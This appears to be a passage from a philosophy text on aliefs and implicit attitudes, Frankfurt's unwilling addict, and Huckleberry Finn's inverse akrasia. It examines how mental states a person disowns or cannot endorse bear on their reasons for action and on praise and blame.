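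Mandelbaum also points out that people will pay more for clothes that a celebrity they admire has worn, but the premium is much smaller if the clothes have since been washed. They don't object to washing itself, but seem to reason unconsciously that it removes whatever the celebrity left behind. Gendler allows that an alief may contain a complete thought. Mandelbaum answers that it is then hard to say how an alief differs from a belief, and he suspects that these states are ordinary beliefs that people hold unconsciously and acquired without good grounds. On this view, the visitor believes both that she is safe and that she is in danger.

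People can hold conflicting beliefs if their minds are divided. Drayson, in *The fragmented mind*, discusses an example from David Lewis, who once believed that Nassau Street ran roughly east to west, that the railway nearby ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. Lewis said that his beliefs formed overlapping fragments, and that different ones guided him in different situations. The visitor's case is harder, because she backs away while saying that she is safe. Other philosophers therefore tie beliefs to purposes as well as to times. They could say that for the purpose of talking and betting, the visitor has the information that she is safe, but for the purpose of keeping her footing, she has the information that she is in danger.

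### In between, or patchy

Schwitzgebel (2008), in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, holds that it is not quite right to say either that such a person has the belief or that he lacks it. In one of his examples, a driver whom later writers call Ben hears that roadworks will close the bridge on his way to work. Ben tells everyone that he will have to go round, but the next morning he sets off for the bridge. He consciously judges that the bridge is closed, but his standing dispositions to speak and act are mixed.

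Gendler denies that the visitor is in between in this way, and she seems to be right. The visitor has nearly all the dispositions of someone who believes the walkway is safe, including a willingness to walk out on it. Schwitzgebel's view is more convincing about Ben, and about a teacher who sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent but feels surprised whenever a black student does well.

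Psychologists would say that this teacher has an *implicit attitude*, an evaluation that affects her reactions but that she may not endorse or even notice. Neil Levy, in *Implicit attitudes and moral responsibility*, agrees with Mandelbaum that such attitudes take part in something like inference. But he thinks they take part in only some of the inferences that beliefs do, and in some odd ones of their own. They respond to only some kinds of evidence, and sometimes to things that aren't evidence. Levy calls them *patchy endorsements* and denies that they are beliefs. His chief example is the "not poison" label. Madva (2015), in *Why implicit attitudes are (probably) not beliefs*, similarly argues that a belief must be sensitive to words such as "not" and "if", and that implicit attitudes don't seem to be.

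The experimental evidence is mixed. *Updating Implicit Evaluations* (2019) describes earlier studies in which people dropped a first impression of someone when asked for their opinion, but still showed it on indirect measures. This suggests that evidence has less effect on implicit attitudes than on explicit ones. But Levy mentions experiments in which people heard that a group they implicitly disliked was hostile to a new group, and then formed a positive implicit attitude to the new group. If they had only associated the two groups, that attitude should have been negative, so they seem to have worked out that their enemy's enemy was a friend. In *Attitude, Inference, Association*, Mandelbaum argues that implicit attitudes are not associations, mainly because reasoning can affect them.

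Experience can change implicit attitudes too. Dasgupta and Greenwald (2001) found that people showed less implicit bias after seeing black people they admired and white people they disliked. Shook and Fazio (2008) found that bias fell over time among white students who had a black roommate. These results don't show whether the people were responding to evidence or forming new associations, since the same experience could cause both.

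### Ordinary beliefs are patchy too

In *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, Marley-Payne objects that ordinary beliefs also respond only partly to evidence. A teenager who thinks he'll get a good job without much work may change his mind when his friends tell him otherwise, but ignore his parents when they say the same thing. A man who eats meat may be unmoved by descriptions of a slaughterhouse, but change his mind when he visits one.

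Beliefs also fail to combine as they should. Someone asked for a four-letter English word ending in "eny" may be unable to think of one, although she knows how to spell "deny". If a belief had to combine readily with *every* other belief, as a strict reading of Stich's test of inferential integration would require, nobody would have any beliefs. Marley-Payne thinks it more plausible that a belief must combine with enough others. But many states that people can't put into words pass this weaker test. In the 2006 Wimbledon final, Roger Federer hit three backhands to one side to keep Rafael Nadal there, then two hard shots to the other side, which drew a weak return he could put away. He had no time to deliberate, but he was using what he knew about Nadal's speed, the court and the ball. Ben's driving is flexible as well. When he heads for the closed bridge, he brings his dry cleaning because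 the cleaner's is on the old route.

Stammers (2017), in *A Patchier Picture Still*, makes a similar objection to Levy. Levy's view requires a significant gap between the most responsive implicit attitude and the least responsive belief, and Stammers argues that there isn't one. Levy accepts that ordinary beliefs fall short of the ideal, but thinks implicit attitudes fall much further short.

The objection has more force for some of these states than for others. The state that sends Ben towards the bridge guides his choice of errands as well as his steering. The visitor's fear responds to what she sees, and Marley-Payne suggests that jumping up and down on the glass might cure it. But someone who believed the floor might give way would call her children back and shout to the other visitors, and she does neither. Her state is isolated enough that calling it a belief explains little. Albahari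 (2014) takes a compatible position, accepting that aliefs exist but arguing that they explain less than Gendler thinks.

### A reason to step back

The walkway is safe, and the visitor has excellent evidence that it is, so the supposed danger gives her neither an objective nor a subjective reason to step back. If Mandelbaum is right that she also believes she is in danger, then she steps back because of that belief and her wish to stay alive, and the supposed danger is her motivating reason. But a belief held against all her evidence doesn't make stepping back any more sensible.

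Fear can be evidence if it has a good track record, as the guesses of the woman with blindsight do. A climber's unexplained unease about a rope may then give her a reason to check it. But the visitor knows why she is afraid. She would be just as frightened however strong the glass was, so her fear is no evidence that the glass is weak.

A more promising reason is that she is having a horrible time and would feel better on solid ground. This reason doesn't depend on how anyone classifies her state. It is also a reason to do anything else that would calm her equally well, such as closing her eyes. It gives the security guard a reason to lend her his arm, but not to clear the walkway. It may not apply to visitors who came for what the reporter called "the dizzying thrill of vertigo", since they are enjoying their fear.

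The visitor has to feel her fear to have this reason, but she needn't have any thought about it. A dog on the glass could be terrified without reflecting that it was terrified, and it would still have a reason to get off. Gendler holds that an alief can be active without the person's noticing. A visitor might feel quite calm while her legs carry her gradually back towards the rim. She would have no more reason to go that way than Quinn's man has to turn on radios. If she noticed what her legs were doing, she might have a reason to hold the rail, but she would still have none to go back.

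On Smithies and Weiss's theory, the visitor's aversion to being on the glass gives her a reason to leave, whether or not leaving would bring relief. A mere disposition to feel that aversion does too. Suppose she shuts her eyes and walks on calmly. She would be frightened if she looked down, so their theory seems to imply that she still has some reason to turn back. If only relief matters, she has no such reason while her eyes stay shut. This second answer is more plausible, because being on the walkway is no longer bad for her in any way. Smithies and Weiss could reply that she does still have a reason, but one too slight to notice.

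Learning that one has an implicit attitude often gives one a reason to work against it. Suppose a manager is slightly less enthusiastic about a job application when the name on it suggests that the applicant is black. Her reaction gives her no reason to turn the applicant down, but when she learns that she reacts this way, she has a reason to have someone remove the names before she reads the applications. Levy cites orchestras that began to hold auditions behind a screen and then hired many more women. Gendler says that something is amiss when a person's aliefs conflict with her beliefs, and that the person should bring them into line or learn to suppress them. This fits the manager's case well but seems too severe about the Skywalk, where people pay to have that conflict.

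### Partial integration and partial reasons

Integration comes in degrees, but the Skywalk shows that a partly integrated state doesn't simply give a person a weaker version of the reason a full belief would give. A belief that the floor was about to give way would be an overwhelming reason to get off. Suppose the visitor's state is only a hundredth as integrated as such a belief, and gives her a reason only a hundredth as strong. That is still roughly the reason she would have if she had a one in a hundred chance of falling to her death, and nobody should take that risk for a view and a photograph. So visitors who overcome their fear and walk to the middle would be badly irrational, and they plainly aren't. The same goes for anyone who drinks the sugar water.

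Ben's case is the opposite one, but it shows the same thing. His information that the bridge is closed doesn't influence his driving, where he most needs it. Yet he has just as strong a reason to take the detour as a driver who remembers the roadworks. When he has to turn round and arrives late, his colleagues will think he was absent-minded, not that he had less reason than other people to take the detour.

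So the strength of a reason seems to depend on what is at stake and how good the person's evidence is. Integration affects whether she manages to act on the reason. Poor integration is easy to confuse with poor evidence, because a state that ignores most evidence is usually one the evidence doesn't support.

Another suggestion is a threshold of integration, below which a state would give no reason and above which it would give one of full strength. This avoids the absurd result about the Skywalk, but a tiny difference in integration could then determine whether a state gives an overwhelming reason or none. It is also unclear what the threshold would measure. Federer's information about Nadal guides his shots in great detail but might contribute little to a conversation, while Ben's information about the bridge does the reverse.

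Schwitzgebel's view doesn't require a sharp threshold, because "believes" may have borderline cases, just as "tall" does. If it is indeterminate whether someone has a belief, it may also be indeterminate whether the belief gives her a reason. That is different from her having a weak reason, just as a man who spends half of each year in a town may be a borderline resident without being entitled to half a vote.

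The last possibility is to divide up reasons as some philosophers divide up beliefs, but this would be a mistake. In a reply to Marley-Payne, Keith Frankish suggests that people have two kinds of belief, one that they apply through conscious reflection and one that works without reflection. Marley-Payne prefers to say that a person believes something relative to a task. Relative to talking about his journey, Ben believes that the bridge is closed, and relative to driving he believes that it is open. Either description would help a colleague predict what Ben will say and where he will turn, but neither justifies saying that he has a reason to take the detour relative to talking and a reason to take the bridge relative to driving. He has heard that the bridge is closed and has no evidence that it is open, and he can take only one road to work.

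## The unwilling addict

Fear makes the visitor on the Skywalk tremble and back away, but she makes no plans because of it. A heroin addict may plan his whole day around a craving. He remembers which dealers are around on a Sunday, works out what he can sell, and waits until his wife has left for work. He feels the craving and can describe it exactly, so he has conscious access to it, and it guides his choice of means. Yet he hates the craving, and it lacks coherence with his other attitudes because nothing else he wants or values supports it.

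Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) describes an unwilling addict who tries everything he can think of to overcome his desire for the drug, but always fails. He may say that the force that makes him take it is not his own. This is literally false, because the craving is in his mind and nobody else's. Frankfurt wanted to explain how it could still be true in another sense.

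### Wanting to want

Frankfurt's explanation relies on desires about desires. A doctor who treats addicts might want to crave heroin so that he can understand his patients, without wanting to take any. His desire to have the craving is a *second-order desire*. A *second-order volition* is a second-order desire for a particular desire to move one to act. The unwilling addict wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he has a second-order volition for the desire to refrain to move him to act.

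Frankfurt compares the unwilling addict with two other addicts who have the same physical condition. One is a "wanton", Frankfurt's word for a creature without second-order volitions, such as an animal or a small child. He may have the same two conflicting desires, and may be clever about getting heroin, but he doesn't care which desire he acts on. The other is a willing addict, who is delighted with his craving and would try to revive it if it faded. Frankfurt thinks that the willing addict has made his craving his own, while the unwilling addict has withdrawn from his. Sripada (2017) points out in *Frankfurt's Unwilling and Willing Addicts* that neither man controls what he does, so the difference must lie in whether the action expresses his self.

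But a second-order volition is only another desire. Suppose the addict wants his desire to refrain to prevail only because his parents taught him to be ashamed of all pleasure, and he would love to be rid of the shame. His second-order volition then seems as foreign to him as the craving. A third-order desire could favor one over the other, but he might be estranged from that desire too. Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, concludes that higher-order desires only add to the number of competing desires.

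Frankfurt had anticipated the regress. He answered in 1971 that when a person commits himself decisively to a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, so that no further question arises. Watson found this arbitrary, because a person can refuse to consider a question without having answered it.

Frankfurt revised the account twice in the next sixteen years. Scanlon (2002), in *Reasons and Passions*, quotes a 1976 essay in which Frankfurt compares passing thoughts and passions with bodily movements. Some merely happen to a person, as a twitch does. For example, a man who means to compliment an acquaintance may notice a jealous wish to hurt him. By then Frankfurt accepted that the man's disapproval of the wish could not make it foreign to him, because the disapproval might be foreign too. He suggested that a decision might make it foreign instead, since it is hard to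 see how anyone could be a mere bystander to his own decision.

He developed this suggestion in *Identification and wholeheartedness* (1987), where, according to Peeters's *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, he admitted that his talk of decisive commitment had been "terribly obscure". He now explained it by comparing it to checking a sum. Someone who has added up a column of figures can check her answer, then check the check, and so on for ever. At some point she decides to stop because she expects that further checks would only confirm the answer. She could be wrong, but her decision to stop there isn't arbitrary.

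Holton (2009), in *Identification*, objects that an addict who takes a stand against his craving is taking one side in a conflict, not predicting the result of further checks. The addict treats the craving as an "outlaw", with no claim on him. Holton adds that such decisions may still leave a person divided, since he might decide in favour of one desire over a second, the second over a third, and the third over the first.

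By 1992 Frankfurt agreed that nobody can end his ambivalence just by deciding to. An addict can resolve to want only to be clean and find the next day that he is as divided as ever. Frankfurt now held that a person is *wholehearted* when he is satisfied with the desires that move him, meaning that he has no inclination to change them. Taylor objects in *Identification and Quasi-Desires* that this account still rests on a person's attitudes to his own desires, which was the source of the original problem.

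### The mother at the bath

Watson's own account starts from the difference between wanting something and thinking it good. A mother whose baby won't stop screaming has a sudden, momentary urge to drown it in the bath. She wants to do this even though she sees no value in it, not even value outweighed by the reasons against it.

For Watson, a person's values are the principles and ends that he would put forward, in a cool moment and without deceiving himself, as making a life good and defensible. Together with his beliefs, they lead to judgements about what he should do. His motives are whatever moves him, and may include much that he doesn't value. The addict's craving is foreign to him because it persists whatever he thinks good and moves him against his judgement. It can be foreign even if he has no view about his desires. Watson observes that people usually ask which course of action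 is best, and if they want a certain desire to prevail, it is because they have already answered that question.

The regress is less of a problem for this account, because a person can reject one of his values only by relying on others, so he cannot stand back from all of them at once. But he might still be estranged from any one of them. Watson describes a man who was taught as a child that divorce is wicked. He still shrinks from it, and may still call it wicked, although he no longer sees any reason to stay married. Watson also allows that a craving can influence a person's judgement while it lasts, so that an addict sincerely says that one more dose would be worth it. The account relies heavily on its reference to a cool moment to exclude such judgements.

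A desire can arise independently of a person's values without being foreign to that person. Hunger arises this way, but most people value eating partly because they get hungry, and would feel that they had lost something if they lived on tasteless capsules. Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder give less authority to what people think of their desires, and ask instead how well a desire fits with the rest of the person's mind.

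### Bratman's policies

Michael Bratman looks for the addict's own point of view in his plans. His account has several steps:

1. People make plans, and an intention is different from a desire. A woman who intends to visit Leeds on Friday has stopped weighing whether to go. She looks for a ticket and turns down other invitations. As Ally (2025), in *Action, Reason and Will*, explains, Bratman thinks that people need plans to coordinate with one another and with themselves at other times.
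2. People can also form intentions about how to deliberate. To treat a desire as reason-giving is to let its object count in favour of an action when one is deciding what to do. The craving may move the addict even though he refuses to let it count.
3. In *Identification, Decision, and Treating as a Reason* (1996), Bratman proposes that a person identifies with a desire when he decides to treat it as reason-giving and does in fact treat it so.
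4. In later essays he gives the central place to policies, which are intentions about a whole class of occasions. The addict might have a policy of never counting his craving in favour of anything.
5. Such policies help to organise a person's life over time. Because of his policy, the addict deletes the dealer's number, avoids a certain pub and keeps his appointments at the clinic. The policy connects what he decided on Monday with what he does on Friday, and connections of this kind are part of what makes him the same person throughout the week.
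6. That is why the policy has a better claim than a passing desire to represent where he stands.

A policy therefore gets its authority from its role in a person's life, and the regress never starts. The account also applies when a person's values don't settle which option to choose. A man who thinks medicine and teaching equally worthwhile can still commit himself to one of them, and from then on give more weight to whatever helps him pursue it.

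But a craving can organise a life too. Suppose our addict has planned his jobs, lodgings and friendships around heroin for twenty years, and has broken his policy every week. Bratman can reply that the addict made these plans to get the drug, and never adopted a policy of treating his craving as a reason. But when he carefully weighed one way of getting heroin against another, he treated getting it as an end. The more often he does this, the less his policy organises his life, and the weaker the case that it represents him.

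### Two claims about a disowned desire

All three philosophers give reasons to think that a disowned desire does not *speak for* the agent, meaning that when he acts on it, his action doesn't show where he stands. But it doesn't follow that the desire gives him no reason to act. Someone could accept that the addict's desire doesn't speak for him and still hold that it gives him a reason to take heroin, just as a stranger's request might give him a reason to do what the stranger asks.

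In *Taking Ourselves Seriously*, Frankfurt (2005) denies that merely having a desire gives a person a reason: "What it gives him is a problem." The person must either accept the desire and give it some place among his priorities, or refuse it any place at all. Frankfurt imagines that a desire to kill his beloved son comes to him out of the blue and fills him with revulsion. Firing his pistol would satisfy the desire, but he thinks it preposterous to say that this gives him even a weak reason to fire, outweighed by his love for his son.

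Most people will agree that the father has no reason to shoot his son, but perhaps not because he disowns his desire to do so. On Frankfurt's view, he would have a reason if he accepted the desire wholeheartedly, which is at least as hard to believe. There is nothing good about killing the boy, whatever the father's attitude.

A harmless desire is a fairer test. Watson mentions a man who believes that his sexual desires are the work of the devil. He sees no reason to act on them and doesn't think he loses anything by abstaining. But if he is happily married and wrong about the devil, he probably does lose something. He still has a reason to act on his desires, although he refuses to count it.

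On several theories of reasons, disowning a desire is irrelevant. *A New Theory of Humean Reasons?* (Bedke, 2008) summarises Mark Schroeder's theory as holding that a reason for an action is a truth that helps to explain why the action will promote the object of one of the person's desires. If a dealer is standing on the corner, that is a reason for the addict to go there, whether or not he hates his craving. Jonathan Dancy, according to *Desires, Reasons, and Causes* (Darwall, 2003), holds that the fact that someone desires a thing is never itself a normative reason. For Dancy, then, the willing addict's craving is no more a reason than the unwilling addict's. Disowning a desire matters only if desires can give reasons and something can stop them from doing so.

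### Splashing in puddles

In *Desires, Whims and Values*, Hubin defends a theory of this kind. He is a "neo-Humean", who thinks a person's reasons depend ultimately on what she herself wants or values. On the simplest version of the view, every basic desire gives a reason. Hubin answers most of the usual counterexamples much as Mark Schroeder does. He says a weak reason is easy to miss when stronger ones "swamp" it, just as passengers in a speedboat can't tell from the ride whether a second, feeble propeller is pushing the other way. He adds that a woman who feels a sudden whim to step off a cliff may only be toying with the thought of wanting to jump.

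He finds this defence much less convincing for what he calls *alien desires*, such as the unwilling addict's craving. A whim is usually weak, so any reason it gives is easy to overlook, but a craving can be persistent and very strong. If the strength of a reason depends on the strength of the desire, the addict may have most reason to take heroin when the craving is strongest.

One solution is to say that only a person's values give her reasons. But suppose Hubin is walking home in the rain from a formal event and has a whim to take off his shoes and stamp through the puddles, which wouldn't spoil any other plans. He seems to have a reason to do it, although puddle-stamping isn't among his values. We could say that he values acting on impulse, but the whim seems to give him a reason even if he doesn't. Hubin therefore proposes that values give reasons, and that any other desire can too unless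 it conflicts with what the person values.

| Version of the theory | Does the addict's craving give him a reason? | Does the whim about the puddles give a reason? |
|---|---|---|
| Every basic desire gives a reason | Yes | Yes |
| Only values give reasons | No | No |
| Every desire gives a reason unless it conflicts with a value | No | Yes |

The third version gives the most natural answers about these two examples, but it needs an account of conflict, which Hubin admits he hasn't supplied. Suppose someone who has a whim to splash in puddles also values punctuality, and splashing would make him two minutes late. His whim conflicts with a value in some sense, but he still seems to have a small reason to splash and a slightly larger one not to. Perhaps only a deeper conflict can cancel a reason, as when what a person wants is itself contrary to what he values.

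Even then, why should conflict cancel a reason instead of giving the person a stronger reason on the other side? Hubin answers that people who govern themselves must be able to exclude some desires from their deliberation. That explains why the addict is entitled to ignore his craving when he plans his life. But the filter also seems to imply that the man who fears the devil has no reason to enjoy his marriage, and Hubin's answer doesn't explain why that would be so. The man's values may exclude the desire only because he believes something false.

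### The craving or the discomfort?

Even the unwilling addict seems to have one reason to take heroin. He is sweating and shaking, he can't think about anything else, and a dose would give him some hours of peace. He disowns his craving but not his wish to stop feeling like this. Watson recognises such reasons, but says they are reasons to get *rid* of the desire. Satisfying it is one way to do that, and he suggests tranquillizers or a cold shower as others.

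We can separate the craving from the discomfort to find out which one supplies the reason. Suppose a harmless pill would end the craving for a day. The unwilling addict can take the pill, and he then has no use for the heroin. Most desires aren't like this. If Nora wants tea, a pill that stopped her wanting it would be a poor substitute. The willing addict would turn down the pill, since he likes wanting heroin.

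Now suppose that the addict has built up such a tolerance that today's dose of heroin will make no difference to how he feels, and he knows it. Taking it would still satisfy his desire, which is for the drug itself. He may well take it, but it is hard to see what reason he has to. Both cases suggest that his reason comes from the discomfort.

Smithies and Weiss would probably disagree about the second case. If the addict still feels drawn to the heroin, their theory implies that this attraction gives him some reason to take it, just as the yen for paint gives the man who feels it a reason. They can add that the addict has much stronger reasons to refuse. But they need to explain why a violent craving gives only a modest reason, and they can't simply appeal to his rejection of the craving, because they hold that a feeling can give a reason without support from the person's beliefs about value.

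Discomfort may itself involve desire. Katz (2008), in *Hedonic Reasons as Ultimately Justifying and the Relevance of Neuroscience*, suggests that how good or bad an experience feels can be the basis of reasons for action. But some theories explain pleasure by desire and others don't, as Heathwood notes in *Desire-Based Theories of Reasons, Pleasure, and Welfare*. If a feeling is unpleasant because the person wants it to stop, then the addict's reason does come from a desire, but that desire is for relief, which he fully accepts wanting, rather than for heroin.

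The claim that a disowned desire gives no reason is partly right. The unwilling addict can have a reason to do what his craving moves him to do, and it may be a strong one if he is in a cell overnight with no other source of relief. But he has this reason because he is suffering, not because he desires the drug. A doctor who cares about him has a reason to ease his withdrawal, but no reason to prefer heroin if another medicine would work as well with less harm.

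### Is it better to be undivided?

Scanlon observes that Frankfurt's interest shifted from moral responsibility to an ideal of psychic health. In his later work, Frankfurt treats wholeheartedness as worth having for its own sake. Brunning (2015) argues in *Integration, Ambivalence, and Mental Conflict* that people don't need a mind free of conflict to act and live well, and that they shouldn't always aim for one.

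The examples of the three addicts support his view. The unwilling addict could become undivided by losing his craving or by ceasing to mind it. Frankfurt allows that people can accept a desire "in weary resignation", without approving of it. If the addict did this, his attitudes would fit together better, but he would probably be worse off, because his hatred of the craving is what makes him go to the clinic.

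In reply to the charge that ambivalence prevents people from acting, Brunning develops David Velleman's suggestion that the harm usually comes from how people respond to their ambivalence. Velleman discusses the Rat Man, a patient of Freud's who both loved and hated his father. Frankfurt might say that the Rat Man needed to side wholeheartedly with his love. Velleman thinks he was ill because he had tried to do just that, repressing his hatred instead of living with both feelings.

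Some situations also call for mixed feelings. A woman whose father dies after a painful illness may be both heartbroken and relieved, and if she felt only one of these, she would be missing something about what had happened. Inner conflict can also be better than consistency when a person would be better without the attitude they reject. Scanlon imagines a husband who has to remind himself to consider his wife's feelings. She may reasonably wish that he did it spontaneously, but she would hardly be better off if he stopped reminding himself and became consistently thoughtless.

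Brunning grants that one kind of ambivalence impairs agency, because it distorts a person's ability to be moved by his desires and to make decisions. The addict may be in this condition on his worst days. But Brunning thinks the addict needs a capacity to tolerate difficult states of mind without becoming passive as they change. An addict who can sit through an evening's craving without taking heroin or pretending he doesn't want it has this capacity, even though the craving still conflicts with everything he values.

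## Huckleberry Finn acts against his own judgment

Huckleberry Finn, like the unwilling addict, acts on a desire that he rejects, but in his case most of us are glad. In Mark Twain's 1884 novel, Huck is rafting down the Mississippi with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. As they near the place where Jim will be free, Huck starts to feel guilty. Everyone he knows thinks that people can own slaves, so he believes that he is helping to rob Jim's owner, Miss Watson, who never did him any harm. He decides to turn Jim in, and at once feels "light as a feather". As Huck paddles off in a canoe to do it, Jim calls out that Huck is the best friend he has ever had. Two men hunting for runaway slaves then ask Huck whether the man on his raft is black or white. He tries to tell them the truth but can't, and says that the man is white. To stop them from looking, he tricks them into thinking that the man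 is his father and has smallpox. He returns to the raft ashamed of himself.

*Akrasia* is acting against one's own judgment of what is best. In *Praise, blame and the whole self*, Arpaly and Schroeder (1999) call Huck's case *inverse akrasia* because what he does is better than what he thinks he should do.

The case is hard for anyone who holds that a mental state must pass through a person's deliberation, or have his endorsement, to count as his own. Huck deliberates, finds no excuse for not turning Jim in, and afterwards blames his failure on weakness. By the tests that Frankfurt, Watson and Bratman apply to the addict, Huck's reluctance seems as foreign to him as the craving is to the addict. Watson's appeal to what a person would say in a cool moment doesn't help, since Huck is never calmer than just after he decides to betray his friend. Yet most readers think his lie shows something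 good about him.

### Soft-hearted, lucky or unsure

Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, reads the episode as a conflict between morality and sympathy. He points out that all of Huck's reasons, his principles and arguments, favor turning Jim in, and only his feelings oppose it. When Jim calls Huck his best friend, Huck loses his enthusiasm for the plan and a moment later feels sick, without thinking about what friends owe each other.

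Bennett is glad that sympathy wins, and thinks that people should revise their principles when they can't bear the results. But he doesn't always trust sympathy, since a mother who can't stand her sick child's screams may keep the doctor away. *Mr Bennett on Huckleberry Finn* (1975) takes him to imply that people act irrationally when sympathy overrides their morality. On that view, Huck is lucky that his sympathy led him to do the right thing.

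In *Moral Worth*, Arpaly agrees that Huck would deserve no praise if he were moved only by something like the fondness people have for animals with big eyes, and that he would not then be acting for a reason. But she suggests that Huck has come to see Jim as a person, although he never concludes that Jim is his equal, and that this is largely why he can't betray him. On the raft, Huck has found that Jim talks as he does, knows much the same things and shares his superstitions. He has even apologised to Jim, which is unthinkable in a society that regards black people as less than human. His case is the opposite of that of someone with liberal opinions who crosses the road to avoid a person of another race. On this reading, Huck protects Jim for the reason that makes it right to protect him, although he doesn't know that it is a good reason or that he is acting on it.

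These readings differ about what Huck would do in other circumstances. If he is merely squeamish, a slave hunter crying over his lost reward might have moved him just as easily as Jim did. If he is responding to Jim as a person, the slave hunter's tears should matter much less to him than Jim's freedom.

Zoë Johnson King argues that even this more perceptive Huck does the right thing by accident. Her principle is that someone does a certain kind of thing accidentally if she has no idea that she is doing it. In *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn*, Holton gives riding a bicycle as a counterexample. To turn left, a cyclist first turns the handlebars briefly to the right, which makes the bicycle lean left. Most cyclists have no idea that they do this, but they don't do it by accident, because they have learned to do it and do it reliably when they need to.

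Holton nevertheless doubts that Huck is so unaware. When Twain prepared the episode for a reading tour in 1895, he added a line in which Huck, on his way to betray Jim, can't tell whether he is doing right or wrong. If Huck has no settled judgment, he isn't acting against one. Holton also finds it hard to see how Huck could knowingly treat Jim as an equal without suspecting that there was something good about it. Holton thinks it is possible but rare to act for a moral reason without any awareness of doing so, which he calls *moral blindsight*. Clarke (2020) also argues in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience* that Twain's text doesn't support the lessons that Bennett and Arpaly draw from it.

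Arpaly has replied that her argument doesn't depend on reading Twain correctly. It does require that people like the Huck she describes be possible, and Holton's doubts are a good reason not to assume that they are common. But even Huck as Holton reads him is a problem for theories that require endorsement. His concern for Jim affects his deliberation only by unsettling him, and he lies to the men without having concluded that he should.

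James Montmarquet denies that Huck deserves praise, because Huck doesn't believe that he should help Jim. Craig Taylor answers in *Huck Finn, Moral Reasons and Sympathy* (2012) that many everyday moral responses to other people don't rest on moral beliefs. For example, a woman who catches a stranger as he stumbles deserves some credit, even though she didn't first judge that she ought to.

### The whole self

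Arpaly and Schroeder explain our admiration for Huck by saying that praise and blame depend on a person's *whole self*, rather than a privileged part of it such as reason or second-order desires. An action expresses the person to the degree that the beliefs and desires behind it are integrated with the rest of her personality. They are well integrated if they are deep and don't conflict much with her other deep beliefs and desires. Integration resembles coherence with other attitudes, except that conflict with a shallow attitude counts for little.

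In later work, Arpaly gauges how deep a concern is by how much it takes to stop someone from acting on it, how far it affects her emotions, and what it leads her to notice. A bird-lover, for instance, will spot a bird on the roof that other people miss. Depth doesn't depend on endorsement, since a woman may care deeply about a man while believing that she shouldn't, or without realising that she does. It also differs from strength of feeling at a given moment, because someone who is thirsty may feel her desire for a soda more intensely than her concern for her friends.

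Huck's concern for Jim is deep by these signs, because it shapes how he treats Jim and he fails to overrule it despite a determined attempt. He learned his racist opinions from the people around him, but Arpaly takes the strength of his concern to show that these opinions are shallow. His concern therefore conflicts with his stated beliefs but not much with anything deep.

People who act on a passing impulse deserve less credit than Huck. Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister, had attacks of compassion for the regime's victims, which he regarded as weakness and overcame fairly easily. Arpaly imagines that one evening he is too tired to resist and lets a Jewish acquaintance leave Germany. Even if he acts for the same reason as Huck, he deserves hardly any credit, because his compassion is shallow and conflicts with his deep racism. Arpaly also describes a woman who gives to charity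 because someone rings on a Sunday morning and her credit card is close to the bed. She too gives for a moral reason, but her concern is too slight to deserve much praise.

The theory is less convincing about blame. In *Inverse enkrasia and the real self*, Rudy-Hiller imagines that Huck overcomes his reluctance and hands Jim over. Huck acts on a judgment that comes entirely from his upbringing and has nothing to do with what he cares about. His action therefore doesn't express his deeper self, but he still seems blameworthy. Arpaly and Schroeder could reply that a belief must have some depth to override a concern as strong as Huck's. Rudy-Hiller answers that people can follow a rule without caring about it. For example, someone who has kept kosher since childhood may suddenly realise that the rules mean nothing to him. If Huck is like that, he can deserve some blame even if his judgment has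 no depth, though depth may affect how much he deserves.

### From praise to reasons

A theory of praise and blame does not tell us what anyone has reason to do. Clancy (2017), in *What Counts as Desiring the Actual Good?*, points out that a person could in principle deserve praise for a wrong action or blame for a right one. A person's reasons also don't always depend on how deep their attitudes are. If Goebbels's hatred is deep, that makes him more blameworthy for his crimes, but few people would say that it gives him a better reason to commit them. Jim's freedom is an objective reason for anyone to protect him, including a boy who met Jim that morning and hardly cares what happens to him.

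We need a further premise to reach a conclusion about reasons. One candidate is that a desire gives a person a reason to the extent that it is deep and doesn't conflict with her other deep desires. Huck's concern would then give him a strong reason, and the addict's craving might give him none. But this premise also implies that a thoroughly committed bigot has strong reasons to be cruel, and that the woman who feels like smelling a rose has almost no reason to smell it.

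A better premise is that a person's evidence can give her a reason even when she is unable to draw the right conclusion from it. Everything Huck has seen of Jim supports the conclusion that Jim is a person like himself, with as good a claim to be free, so on this premise Huck has a subjective reason to protect him. Smithies and Weiss's reflective access constraint allows for this, since it concerns what Huck could rationally believe, not what he does believe. He would have this reason even if his concern for Jim were shallow. Whether he acts *for* it depends on whether what he has seen of Jim is why he cannot betray him.

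### Acting rationally against one's best judgment

Huck may seem irrational for doing what he thinks he shouldn't, even if he has a good reason to protect Jim. Tenenbaum explains that, for Davidson, akratic actions are irrational because they violate the *principle of continence*, the principle that people should do what they judge best in light of all their available reasons. Arpaly rejects this view in a paper from 2000 and in *Unprincipled Virtue* (Arpaly 2003).

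One of her examples, which *acting rationally* (2019) discusses, is a graduate student called Emily. Emily believes that she should finish her doctorate in chemistry, but she grows restless and unhappy. The work doesn't suit her talents or preferences, and this is what makes her unhappy, although she never considers it as a reason to leave. One day she quits, still believing that she ought to stay. Arpaly's argument that this can be rational runs roughly as follows:

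1. A person's best judgment is itself a belief, and it may be a poor one given everything else she believes and wants. Emily's judgment ignores much of what she knows about the course.
2. People can respond to considerations without deliberating about them. What makes Emily unhappy is also what counts against staying.
3. How rational an action is depends on how well it responds to all of the person's reasons, and her best judgment may take account of only some of them.
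4. So a person can sometimes be more rational in acting against her best judgment than in following it.

Arpaly doesn't claim that Emily is perfectly rational. In a passage that *Rational Akrasia* (2009) quotes, she says that following a bad judgment can make someone significantly irrational, while acting against it would make her "only trivially so". This is compatible with Smithies and Weiss's view that acting against one's judgment is always at least somewhat irrational. A defender of Davidson's principle will say that Emily has failed by her own standards. Arpaly can agree and add that spending years on the wrong course would be a worse failure.

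The second premise needs the most care. Suppose Emily is restless only because she is short of iron. She still quits, and her reasons for leaving are just as good, but she is right only by luck. We could tell the two cases apart by asking whether more suitable work or iron tablets would have relieved her restlessness. Emily herself may not know which case she is in. So Arpaly's conclusion is of little use as advice, because a person who knew that her best judgment was mistaken would already have changed it.

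It is less clear that Huck is rational. He has good evidence that Jim is a person like himself, but he is a boy, and every adult he trusts has told him that slavery is right. But if he is responding to the right reason, he can deserve praise whether or not he is fully rational.

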